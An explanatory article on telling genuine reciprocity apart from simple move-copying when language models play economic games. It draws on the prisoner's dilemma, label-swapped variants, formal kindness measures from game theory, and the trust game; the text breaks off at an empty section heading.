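# Games with Unequal Roles as Tests of Reciprocity in Language Models

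## Reciprocity, copying and why the players' roles matter

Reciprocity means helping a partner because the partner helped, or harming a partner because the partner harmed. Economists and biologists use it to explain why strangers often cooperate without a contract. In the last few years, researchers have looked for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on enormous amounts of human writing to continue a piece of text. The researchers usually use small games from experimental economics, played for points. In the most popular of these games, a player that returns kindness makes the same moves as one that copies its partner's last move. Reciprocating and copying lead to different moves only in games that give the two players different roles, stakes or preferences.

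### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

In economics, a game is a situation in which each player chooses an action and each player's result depends on what everyone chose. The result is a number called the payoff, which could be points, dollars, or years in prison counted as a negative number. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far.

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, neither seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The textbook payoffs are 3, 1, 5 and 0, and *Skill Issue* (2026), which compares the skills of language models across languages, still uses them. The player's own payoff stands first in each cell:

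| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cares only about its own points should defect. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The same reasoning applies to both players, so each ends up with 1 point when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

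That settles the one-shot game, in which the players meet once and no later round can reward good behaviour. In a repeated game, each player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won.

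Suppose the game stops after each round with probability *w*. If *w* = 0.1, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, a player can then expect 30 points from always cooperating, 14 from always defecting (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine or so that follow), and about 26 from alternating between defection and cooperation. Always cooperating has a higher expected score than either alternative as long as *w* is below one third.

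A completely selfish player may therefore cooperate for as long as its partner would retaliate against defection. This is usually called direct reciprocity, which Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, summarize as "If I cooperate now, you may cooperate later". It is distinct from reciprocity as a motive, since a player can benefit from cooperating without being kind.

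Cooperation between selfish players can break down when both know which round is the last. A selfish player defects in the last round because nothing follows it, expects the partner to do the same, and therefore defects in the round before, and so on back to the first. Pal and colleagues told five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Four cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 defected only in the last. Cooperation in a known last round can't be meant to secure later cooperation, unless the model failed to think about the ending. It could still be copying, since the partner had just cooperated in round nine.

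### How a language model plays

A language model receives the game only as text and has no memory of it between requests, so an ordinary computer program runs the match. Later studies adopted the format used by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. Each request contains the rules and payoffs, the history of the rounds so far, and a question asking for the next move. The program sends a request to each player, reads the two answers, calculates the scores and adds the round to the history, and repeats this for ten rounds. Akata and colleagues labelled the options F and J because the words "cooperate" and "defect" might bias the model's choice. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games using the same three-part request, and drew the pair of letters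 at random for each trial.

Pal and colleagues mostly replaced the running match with single questions. Their prompt describes one previous round and ends, "Do you choose L or R? Give only the character as output." They asked each model this 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and asked for an opening move another 50 times. The answers reveal something close to the model's whole rule, whereas a match shows only one path through the game. *Skill Issue*, by contrast, has the players exchange free messages before each choice, so they can make promises and lie.

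Without such messages, a model learns only which option its partner chose, for example that the other player chose J. A system trained to continue text could plausibly reply with J too, without using the payoffs at all. Models do seem to respond to surface features of these texts. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. This does not change the incentives, yet cooperation changed by as much as 64 percentage points.

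### Two rules, one set of moves

The definition of reciprocity comes from economics. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, defined positive reciprocity as a motivation to repay another person's generous or helpful acts with generous or helpful acts. Cox also called it "conditional kindness", in contrast to an altruist's unconditional kindness, and designed an experiment to distinguish the two. Because a reciprocator's help is conditional, it should disappear when the partner's help is removed. Retaliation is conditional in the same way, but it repays harm with harm.

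Copying means repeating the label, amount or position of the partner's last move, whatever its effect. People do something similar in experiments where group members can pay into a common pot that benefits everyone: they give more when others give more. This is usually explained as reciprocity, but conformity, which means doing what others do because they do it, could also explain it. In *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision*, Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005) proposed an experiment to separate the two.

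For example, a reciprocator and a copier might each play the prisoner's dilemma against a partner who cooperates, defects once and then cooperates again. Both players open with J, where J stands for cooperation and F for defection.

| Round | Partner's move | What the reciprocator goes by | Its move | What the copier goes by | Its move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | Nothing yet | J | Nothing yet | J |
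| 2 | F | Partner's J gave it 3, where F would have given 0 | J | Partner's last letter was J | J |
| 3 | J | Partner's F gave it 0, where J would have given 3 | F | Partner's last letter was F | F |
| 4 | J | Partner's J gave it 5, where F would have given 1 | J | Partner's last letter was J | J |

The moves are the same in every round, even though the reasons for them differ from round 2 onwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always leaves the other player better off, by 3 points if that player cooperates and by 4 if it defects, and both players use the same letter, J, for cooperating. "Answer a kind act with a kind act" and "answer J with J" therefore prescribe the same move, so playing more than these four rounds would not help to distinguish reciprocity from copying.

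Writers on the subject often treat reciprocity and copying as the same thing. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) describe tit-for-tat as an algorithm that "mimics the previous move of its partner, by definition displaying perfect reciprocity". They are more careful about their own learning agents, which they say match how much good the partner does rather than mimic its actions, and they warn that the method does not carry over to asymmetric games. Affonso's fixed opponents include both tit-for-tat and "mirror", which copies the opponent's last action, though as Affonso describes them, the two can differ only in the opening round.

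### What the reciprocity index picks up

Affonso measures reciprocity with an index, the rate of cooperation after the partner cooperated minus the rate after the partner defected:

reciprocity index = P(C | C) − P(C | D)

A player that always cooperates scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always defects scores 0 − 0 = 0. Tit-for-tat scores 1, as do the reciprocator in the table and the copier. Affonso's 25 models score from slightly below zero to almost 0.9, and he describes the ones near the top as close to tit-for-tat. That is a fair description of their moves, but it fits a copier and a reciprocator equally well.

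The index can also be high for a player that ignores its partner and repeats its opening move for all ten rounds. Suppose it plays two games against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout the first and defecting throughout the second. In the first game the partner always cooperates, so nine of the player's choices follow cooperation, and all nine are cooperative. In the second the partner cooperates once and then defects to the end, so one choice follows cooperation and eight follow defection, and all nine are defections. Over the two games combined, P(C | C) is 9 out of 10 and P(C | D) is 0 out of 8, so the index is 0.9. Affonso's data should be less affected, because they include opponents that always cooperate or always defect, and this kind of player scores 0 against them.

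Han and colleagues have a remedy, which is to sort the previous round by both players' moves. Write p(CD) for the chance of cooperating after one's own cooperation and the partner's defection, and likewise for the other three cases. Two contrasts then separate the partner's influence from the player's own habit:

reciprocity = ½ [p(CC) + p(DC) − p(CD) − p(DD)]

persistence = ½ [p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)]

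The stubborn player now scores 0 on reciprocity and 1 on persistence, and tit-for-tat scores the reverse. Persistence was higher than reciprocity in all five models that Han and colleagues tested. The prompts may account for some of this, since each told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish, and a model that followed that instruction would tend to repeat the same move. Reciprocity was still above zero in four of the five models.

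This correction does not distinguish copying from reciprocity, because a copier and a genuine reciprocator both score exactly 1 on the reciprocity contrast. Ten rounds are also weak evidence for any rule, and Han and colleagues report only which textbook strategy a match most resembles.

Departures from tit-for-tat don't help much either in telling copying from reciprocity. In the first experiment by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 went back to cooperating after rounds in which both sides had defected. A copier would have defected there, but so would a player that repays the last thing done to it. In matches that Akata and colleagues ran in 2023, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and cooperated from then on. That doesn't fit the simple form of either rule, though reciprocity could still explain it if the player responds to more than its partner's last move.

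In that experiment, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round 3 when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. A player that only copied the other's moves would ignore information about whether a harm was intended. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was doing more than copying, since it comes from a single old model and the added sentence may simply have made GPT-4 more lenient.

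### Games that pull the rules apart

A better test changes the game, so that the kind reply is a different act from the kindness received.

Some games give the players different choices. In a trust game, a sender risks money that increases before it reaches a receiver, who then decides how much to give back. In a wage-for-effort exchange, an employer pays and a worker decides how hard to work. Other games give the players similar choices but unequal stakes, so a player who matches the partner's amount may return far more or far less help than the partner gave. In turn-taking games, two players must settle on the same option but have different favourites. If a player copies the move of a partner who has just given way, the player takes their own favourite a second time.

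A player that only copies its partner's last move has nothing sensible to copy in a trust game, because the two roles have different choices. In a turn-taking game, copying repays a favour with a harm. Both games therefore test whether language models return kindness when copying would not produce it.

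## Measuring kindness by its effect on the other player

If a man mends his neighbour's fence and the neighbour later brings him a jar of jam, the neighbour has returned the favour in a different form. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner, who argued in 1960 that almost every society has a norm of reciprocity, allowed for such exchanges. The encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of* calls them "heteromorphic", meaning that the goods or services differ but both sides regard them as equal in value.

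To recognize such a repayment, an observer needs to know what each act did for its recipient. The observer can't learn this from the names of the acts, which a small change to the prisoner's dilemma can make misleading.

### Swapping one player's labels

Two players, Row and Column, choose X or Y at the same moment. Each can do the other a favour that costs 1 point and gives the other 3. Row does the favour by playing X, and Column does it by playing Y. Row's payoff stands first in each cell:

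| | Column plays X | Column plays Y (kind) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays X (kind)** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Row plays Y** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |

If both players do the favour, each gains 3 points, gives up 1 and ends up with 2. If only one does it, that player loses 1 and the partner gains 3. Apart from the different names for the two players' kind moves, this is still an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Withholding the favour always saves a player 1 point, but both players do better if both do the favour than if neither does.

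Suppose Column copies Row's last letter. X is a favour when Row plays it but withholds one when Column plays it, and Y does the opposite. Column therefore never cooperates after a kind move and always cooperates after an unkind one, so its reciprocity index is 0 − 1 = −1. The same rule scores +1 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A selfish Row would soon learn to play Y every time, which earns 3 points a round, whereas always playing X loses 1.

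A reciprocating Row does the favour if Column did one in the previous round, and otherwise withholds it. If both players start kindly, this happens:

| Round | Row's move | Column's move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | 2, 2 |
| 2 | X, because Column was kind | X, copying Row's X | −1, 3 |
| 3 | Y, because Column was unkind | X, copying Row's X | 0, 0 |
| 4 | Y, because Column was unkind | Y, copying Row's Y | 3, −1 |
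| 5 | X, because Column was kind | Y, copying Row's Y | 2, 2 |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats. Each player earns 4 points in four rounds, an average of 1 per round, whereas two reciprocators would have averaged 2. A different opening wouldn't help, since all four possible outcomes are in the cycle. Two copiers who start kindly also average 1, alternating between rounds with two favours and rounds with none. If they start with X and X, they both keep playing X, and Row loses a point in every round while Column gains three.

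The swapped game is not a sufficient test by itself. A player that always chose the opposite of its partner's last letter would score +1 in it without considering the payoffs at all. That player would score −1 in the ordinary game, however, so a researcher can catch it by using both. Write *I*₁ for the reciprocity index in the ordinary game and *I*₂ for the index in the swapped one:

response to the effect = ½ (*I*₁ + *I*₂)

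response to the label = ½ (*I*₁ − *I*₂)

A reciprocator scores 1 for reciprocating and 0 for copying, and a copier scores 0 and 1. A player that reciprocates in 60 percent of rounds and copies in the rest scores 0.6 and 0.4. Drawing new letters for every trial, as Affonso did, guards against a model's bias toward a particular letter. It does not separate reciprocating from copying, because both players still cooperate by choosing the same letter.

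### Labels, amounts and positions

A player could copy the name of the other player's move, its number, or its place in a list. Sometimes there is nothing to copy. In other cases, copying produces the same move that a reciprocator would make, so the researcher can't tell copying from reciprocity.

| What the player repeats | Impossible when | Harmless when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label (the option's name) | The players' options have different names | One name is the kind option for both | The name is kind for one player and unkind for the other |
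| Amount (the number chosen) | The player doesn't choose a number, or that number is out of range | A unit costs both players the same and does both the same good | A unit does much more good in one direction |
| Position (the option's place in a list) | The options have no order, or the player's list is too short | The kind option has the same place in both lists | The kind option comes first for one player and last for the other |

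Changing the labels does not prevent other kinds of copying, such as copying an option's position. Suppose the instructions for the swapped game list the kind option first for each player, so that Row chooses between "X or Y" and Column between "Y or X". If Column can see both lists and picks the option in the same position as Row's choice, it will return every favour and look like a perfect reciprocator, even though the game was designed to expose copying. The order of the options therefore has to vary independently of the letters.

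Amounts are harder because matching them is often reasonable. Two friends who take turns paying for lunch would probably spend about the same. Matching fails when money grows as it is sent in one direction but not the other, as in the trust game, where a receiver who sends back exactly what the sender risked leaves the sender with no gain.

### Kindness as a number

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, built a theory of games in which players reciprocate even when doing so lowers their own payoff. He measured the kindness of an act by comparing what a player gives with what the same player could have given, because the size of a gift alone doesn't show how kind it is. Giving 5 points is generous if the alternative was to give nothing, but stingy if the alternative was to give 50.

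In an example from Columbia University lecture slides, a player chooses among four options, which give the player and the partner, in that order, (3, 9), (4, 5), (7, 1) and (−1, −1). Rabin leaves out the last option when calculating a fair payoff because it hurts both of them. Among the other three, the partner gets at most 9 and at least 1, so the midpoint is 5, which Rabin calls the equitable payoff. Giving the partner 9 is therefore kind, giving 5 is neutral and giving 1 is unkind. If the last option counted too, the midpoint would drop to 4, and giving 5 would count as kind merely because the player had not chosen to hurt them both.

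Rabin's theory applies to games in which both players choose without seeing the other's move. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extended it to games in which one player responds to another. They also simplified the measure. Rabin divides kindness by the range of payoffs that the player could have given, whereas they leave it in points:

kindness of *i* to *j* = π*ⱼ*(*a*, *b*) − ½ [max π*ⱼ* + min π*ⱼ*]

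Here π*ⱼ* is the payoff of player *j*, *a* is the strategy player *i* chooses, and *b* is what *i* believes *j* will do. The maximum is taken over all of *i*'s strategies, and the minimum only over those that aren't wasteful. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger admit that they have "no deep justification" for using the midpoint. Another intermediate value would work as well, though it would change the exact numbers.

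In the swapped game, suppose Row expects Column to play Y. Row gives Column 2 points by playing X and −1 by playing Y. The midpoint is 0.5, so X has a kindness of 1.5 and Y a kindness of −1.5. If Row expects Column to play X instead, the payoffs to Column are 3 and 0 and the midpoint is 1.5, so each move's kindness is unchanged. For Column, Y has a kindness of 1.5 and X a kindness of −1.5. Kindness depends on the payoffs and not the letters, so a player who answers kindness with kindness now plays X as Row and Y as Column.

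Whether an act counts as kind depends on the reference point. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, consider both the outcome of an act and the intention behind it, and judge the outcome by comparing the two players' payoffs. By their standard, a player is kind when it deliberately leaves its partner better off than itself. Two favours in the swapped game, at 2 points each, would then be neither kind nor unkind.

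### Repaying a kindness, and what the giver expected

To turn the measure into a prediction, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger assume that each player tries to maximize

own payoff + *s* × (own kindness) × (partner's kindness, as the player sees it)

where *s* says how much the player cares about reciprocity. The product is positive when both are kind or both are unkind, and negative when one is kind and the other is not.

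Suppose Row moves first in the swapped game and Column sees Row's move before choosing. Row plays X, expecting Column to repay the favour, and believes Column would have withheld its own favour after Y. Row therefore believes that X gives Column 2 and that Y would have given it 0. The midpoint is 1, so Row's kindness is 2 − 1 = 1. Column gets 2 + 1.5*s* if it repays the favour and 3 − 1.5*s* if it doesn't, so it repays if *s* exceeds one third.

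If Row had expected nothing in return, Row would have meant X to give Column 3 points. The midpoint would then have been 1.5, and the kindness of X would have been 1.5 instead of 1. A different belief can even make a kind act unkind. In an example from Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, player 1 can end the game, leaving player 2 with 1 point, or let player 2 choose between a good and a bad ending. Letting player 2 choose is kind if player 1 expects the good ending, worth 2 points, and unkind if player 1 expects the bad one.

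A player with only one option has a kindness of zero, because the payoff it gives the other player is both the most and the least it could have given. Rabin illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can only cooperate. The theory predicts that the other player will defect, since people are "not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must".

Rabin also explains why unconditional generosity can't account for a player who cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. In his prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points, and the partner gains 4. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up only 1 point, and the partner gains 5. A player who simply wanted to help would therefore be at least as willing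 to help the defector. Copying could still explain the behavior, so the swapped labels are still necessary.

People's behaviour fits the theory fairly well. *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* describes an experiment that used a prisoner's dilemma played in turn and a small bargaining game, and asked players about their beliefs. The second players behaved much as the theory predicts. About 80 percent of the first players made the best choice for a selfish person, a reciprocator, or both, and nearly all the rest were kinder than the theory allows. The 80 percent includes choices that selfishness explains equally well, so it supports the theory less than it appears to.

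However, people respond to more than payoffs. *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* reports five experiments in which people repaid giving in equal measure but responded more selfishly to taking, even when both had left them with the same amount. A formula that contains only payoffs and beliefs about moves cannot account for that difference. So if a language model responds differently to "your partner gave you 5" and "your partner took 5", it may be behaving much as people do, and the difference alone does not show that it overlooked the payoffs.

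### Can a profitable act be kind?

The rule about wasteful choices looks like a technicality, but it can determine whether reciprocity is possible at all. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, explain this with a firm that pays a wage of 0 or 1 and a worker who then puts in an effort of 0 or 1. The firm earns twice the effort minus the wage, and the worker earns twice the wage minus the effort. (A worker who copied the number would pass this test of reciprocity, despite having a different role from the firm.)

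Suppose the firm is certain that the worker will respond to a high wage with high effort and to a low wage with low effort. The firm then expects each player to get 1 point if it offers the high wage and 0 if it offers the low one. Rabin's method excludes any option that is worse for both players given what the chooser expects, which rules out the low wage. Only the high wage remains, so its kindness is zero. A worker who makes a high effort only in return for kindness will therefore not make one, which contradicts the firm's original expectation.

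*Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory* (Isoni and Sugden, 2018) finds the same contradiction in a simple trust game. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's 2004 method avoids the contradiction by leaving out only choices that are wasteful whatever the other player does when calculating the midpoint. The low wage is not wasteful, because the worker might take a high wage and do nothing, leaving the firm with −1. The low wage therefore counts, so the midpoint is one half and the high wage has a kindness of one half.

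Isoni and Sugden found a flaw in this solution. In their example, player 1 can stop, which gives both players 0, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can choose 1 point for each, or an alternative in which player 1 gains half a point and player 2 loses half a point. By the 2004 method, continuing is kind. But if the alternative gives player 2 half a point instead, stopping becomes wasteful, and continuing is no longer kind. The kindness disappears because of an improvement to an option that player 2 has no reason to choose in either version. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger accepted the criticism and changed the definition so that a choice is wasteful if another choice leaves the chooser at least as well off whatever the partner does, and sometimes better off. Continuing is then neutral in both versions. They say they have never come across another game in which the change matters.

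The technical dispute reflects a disagreement about what kindness is. Isoni and Sugden imagine a worker who concludes that they owe the firm nothing because it raised the wage to increase its profits. They think trust depends instead on what they call reciprocal cooperation, which means doing one's part in an arrangement that benefits both sides because the other has done theirs. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger reply that friends often treat us well partly because they expect to keep enjoying the friendship, and that this does not make them unkind.

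The dispute matters little for judging whether a player is copying, because both sides think the reply should depend on what the partner's act accomplishes. It matters more when a model fails to repay a favour. If the favour was a profitable investment, the model might be selfish or might follow Rabin's stricter idea of kindness, and a researcher cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

### Agents that matched niceness

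Researchers who train game-playing programs encountered the problem of labels in practice. In 2019, Eccles and colleagues trained programs with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. One of their games, Coins, resembles the prisoner's dilemma with swapped labels. Two players move around a small grid and collect coins in two colours, one for each player. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. If the red player is considerate and takes only red coins, a blue player that copies this behaviour will also take red coins and harm the red player each time.

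Eccles and colleagues gave one player, the "imitator", an additional reward for matching the niceness of its partner. The partner, or "innovator", learned only to increase its own score. They defined the niceness of an action as *Q* − *V*. *V* is the future reward that the imitator can expect before the innovator acts, and *Q* is what it can expect once the innovator has chosen that action. Adding up these differences, with less weight on older actions, gives a total *N* for each player, and the additional reward is

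−(*N* of imitator − *N* of innovator)²

The imitator's reward for reciprocity is highest, at zero, when the two players have been equally nice. In Coins, a trained network's estimates of niceness averaged −0.35 for taking the partner's coins and were close to zero for all other actions. Pairs that included an imitator earned more in total than pairs of selfish players, and a larger share of the coins went to the player of the matching colour.

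The researchers also tested agents that learned to copy the innovator's actions, with no reward for matching its niceness. They used Cleanup, a game in which five players pick apples that grow only if someone clears waste from a river. Groups with these action-copying agents did no better than groups of selfish players. This does not quite show that tit-for-tat fails, because the agents learned the innovator's general habits over many games and did not respond to what it did within a game. When the researchers removed the action copying and kept the reward for niceness, the agents sometimes cooperated, but the results varied between runs.

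Matching niceness can reasonably be called reciprocity, because the imitator's help depends on how its partner, the innovator, treats it, and niceness is measured by what an action does rather than how it looks. The imitator's responses also changed the innovator's behaviour. When innovators that had learned to clean the river kept training without imitators, they soon contributed less.

The first objection is that the squared difference penalizes an imitator as heavily for being nicer than its partner as for being less nice. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, by contrast, a player always values being kinder to a kind partner, and is limited only by the payoff it must give up. The imitator is therefore still copying an amount, though of benefit rather than money.

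The two measures also use different reference points. *V* already accounts for what the innovator usually does, so an innovator that always helps has a niceness of zero. By Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure, its help would still be kind because it could have refused. An imitator would still learn to help this innovator, since an unhelpful action would put the imitator's own niceness below zero, but it would be keeping to the innovator's usual standard. That is close to conformity, and Eccles and colleagues suggest that a version based on conformity might describe people better when a whole group shares the benefit.

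A more serious objection is that the imitator never learns what is good for its partner. Its network learns how the innovator's actions affect the imitator's own reward, then applies the same estimates to the imitator's actions. This works only if the players have the same choices and payoffs. Even in Coins, the researchers had to swap the colours in the network's observations of the innovator so that "my colour" meant the same thing for both players.

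*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between predicting what a partner will do and giving weight to how the partner fares. In its experiments, agents that learned to predict their partner did not cooperate unless their own objective also included the partner's outcomes. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, a player gives those outcomes positive weight after kindness and negative weight after unkindness. The partner's outcomes enter the imitator's reward only through the comparison of niceness, which uses the imitator's own payoffs as a proxy for them.

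Niceness matching is a limited kind of reciprocity. Unlike label copying, it responds to the effects of actions, but it measures those effects from the wrong player's side and aims for equality. Varying the payoffs would distinguish it from fuller reciprocity. If one player could help by giving up a tenth as much as the other would have to, a reciprocator might well return several times the good it had received, while a niceness matcher would have a reason to stop once the two were even. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn what others value, makes the related point that a model fitted to a narrow range of situations is informative only about that range.

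## The trust game and the rules a receiver might follow

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe designed the version of the trust game that most researchers still use. They called it the "investment game" in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). The sender and the receiver make different decisions, but both choose a number of dollars, so a receiver can copy the sender's number.

### Ten dollars, tripled

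Berg and colleagues put the senders in one room and the receivers in another, and gave everyone ten $1 bills. Each sender had one anonymous partner in the other room. The game had two steps:

1. The sender chose how many of the ten bills to send. The experimenters tripled this amount before passing it on.
2. The receiver chose how much of the tripled money to send back, and kept the rest.

If the sender sends *x* dollars and the receiver returns *y*, the sender finishes with 10 − *x* + *y* dollars and the receiver with 10 + 3*x* − *y*. For example, if the sender sends $5, the receiver gets $15. If the receiver then returns $7, the sender finishes with $12 and the receiver with $18.

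Each pair played once, and neither the other players nor the experimenters could tell who had made which choice, so a receiver had no reputation to protect. A completely selfish receiver keeps everything, and a selfish sender who foresees this sends nothing, leaving each with $10. If the sender had sent everything, the pair would have had $40 between them instead of $20.

Most people did not play this way. Of the 32 senders, 30 sent money, and the average was $5.16. Cox gives the average return as $4.66, so the average sender lost about 50 cents by trusting a stranger. Receivers varied widely. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online summary of the experiment, of the 28 receivers whose partner sent more than $1, twelve gave back $1 or nothing and another twelve gave back more than their partner had sent.

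Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of what the earlier players had done. On average, senders sent $5.36 and got back $6.46, a profit of $1.10. The summary may have strengthened receivers' wish to repay trust, but it also showed them what earlier receivers had returned, and some may simply have conformed. The change in returns was significant only at the 10 percent level. *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, a later replication, found weaker and more mixed effects.

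The finding that people are willing to send money has been more robust. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, changed how they presented the game and used a questionnaire to make players think strategically. To their surprise, none of these changes reduced the amounts people sent.

### Four ways to choose a return

A receiver who gets $15 because the sender sent $5 could follow any of several rules to decide how much to return. The table shows four of them, with a multiplier of 3 and both players starting with $10.

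| Receiver's rule | Formula | Sender sends $2 | Sender sends $5 | Sender sends $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the same amount | *y* = *x* | $2 | $5 | $10 |
| Return the same share | *y* = 3*x*²/10 | $1.20 | $7.50 | $30 |
| Return a fixed third | *y* = 3*x*/3 | $2 | $5 | $10 |
| Equalise final money | *y* = 2*x* | $4 | $10 | $20 |

A receiver can copy the sender by returning the same number of dollars, *x*, or by matching the share the sender gave up and returning *x*/10 of the 3*x* that arrived. A receiver can also return a fixed third of what arrives, however much the sender risked. An equaliser returns the amount *y* that leaves both players with the same total, so that 10 − *x* + *y* = 10 + 3*x* − *y*. A receiver could follow any of these rules without caring whether the sender had been kind.

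Returning the amount sent and returning a third of the tripled amount are different rules, but they produce identical returns because the experimenters multiply the amount sent by three. In both cases the return ratio, *r* = *y*/(3*x*), is one third.

On average, receivers return roughly what they were sent. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) reports that receivers in that collection returned an average of 0.372 of what they received, or about $1.12 for each dollar sent at a multiplier of 3. The economist Colin Camerer reached a similar conclusion in a survey quoted in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2006): "The fact that the return to trust is around zero seems fairly robust."

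A receiver who returns about a third of the money on average could therefore be returning the amount sent or sharing a fixed fraction of what they received. Yan and colleagues always used a multiplier of 3, so the ratios they obtained from language models, some near the human average and some below it, are ambiguous in the same way.

The average return also may not describe the rule that any receiver followed. When Cox ran the game with 32 new pairs, 13 senders sent all $10. Four of their receivers returned nothing, three returned $20, leaving both players with equal money, and only one returned $10. Seven other senders sent $5, and none of their receivers returned $5. Returning exactly the amount sent was evidently rare in that group.

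Returning exactly the amount sent may be more common in other experiments. In *The Problem with All-or-nothing Trust Games*, Schniter, Sheremeta and Shields (2015) found that 24 percent of receivers returned exactly $10 after the sender sent $10. Some of these receivers may have been returning a third of what they received, or making sure that the sender didn't lose money by trusting them.

The averages from the original experiment don't fit a single rule either. EconPort gives an average return of $7.17 when the sender sent $5, close to the $7.50 that a receiver who copied the sender's share would return. But when the sender sent $10, that receiver would return all $30, and the actual average was $10.20. That average is close to the $10 that a receiver who copied the amount would return, but the same rule would return only $5 when the sender sent $5. The most likely explanation is that different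 receivers followed different rules, though only six senders sent $5 and five sent $10.

### When larger gifts bring larger returns

Under all four rules, the receiver returns more when the sender sends more. A larger gift gives the receiver more money to return, so this increase need not reflect gratitude for greater trust. As Cox notes, a receiver whose partner sends nothing cannot return anything. Even a receiver who picked at random from the possible amounts would return $3 on average after being sent $2, and $15 after being sent $10.

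The return ratio removes this effect because it divides the amount returned by the amount available. However much the sender sends, the ratio stays at one third for a receiver who copies the amount sent or returns a fixed third, and at two thirds for the equaliser. So if a receiver's ratio rises with the amount sent, none of these three rules can explain it.

A reciprocator's return ratio should rise with the amount sent. Suppose the receiver thinks the sender expected nothing back. The sender's choice then gives the receiver between $10 and $40 in total, with a midpoint of $25. By Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure, sending *x* has a kindness of (10 + 3*x*) − 25 = 3*x* − 15. That is −9 for $2, zero for $5 and 15 for $10, so a receiver who repays kindness has a reason to return money after $10 and none after $2. If the receiver thinks the sender expected a fixed share back, the kindness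 values are closer to zero, but $5 is still neutral.

But other receivers can have a rising ratio too. One who copies the sender's share returns a fifth of the money after $2 and all of it after $10. An equaliser's ratio can also rise if the receiver starts with no money, as in many later versions of the game. The equaliser then returns 2*x* − 5 dollars, or nothing when that is negative, so the ratio is zero after $2, one third after $5 and one half after $10. After $5, the equaliser returns $5, the same as a receiver who copies the amount sent or one who always returns a third.

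In the experiment by Schniter and colleagues, receivers started with nothing. Senders who sent $6 or less lost about 53 percent of what they sent on average, while those who sent more gained about 20 percent. Receivers may have been rewarding greater trust, but they could also have been equalising payoffs, since a sender paired with an equaliser would lose money by sending less than $5 and make a profit by sending more.

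A second group of players, whose senders could send only $10 or nothing, provides better evidence. Senders in the first group could also choose any amount in between. Receivers who were sent $10 returned $12.71 on average in the first group and $10.03 in the second. In both cases the receiver had $30 and the sender had nothing, so none of the four rules predicts a difference. Receivers may have been more grateful to a sender who could have sent $7 and still chose $10.

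The difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.053). The midpoint formula predicts no difference, because the most and the least that the sender could give were the same in both groups. If the difference is real, people judge kindness by more of the rejected options than just the two extremes.

People do not reliably return a larger share after a larger gift. In the original experiment, the average returns reported by EconPort work out at 48 percent of the available money after $5 and 34 percent after $10. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* also reports a return rate that fell as the investment rose, even though the receivers started with nothing and would have had to return a larger share of larger investments to equalise payoffs. A flat or falling return rate in a language model would therefore not be obviously unlike human behaviour.

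Studies also differ in how they calculate the ratio. *The determinants of trust*, which used large samples from six countries, let receivers give back some of their own starting money as well, and divided the amount returned by 3*x* + 10, where *x* is the amount sent. With that denominator, the ratio for a receiver who always returns exactly the amount sent rises from 12.5 percent for $2 to 25 percent for $10. This increase can look like a response to trust, even though the receiver is only copying the amount.

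### Changing the multiplier

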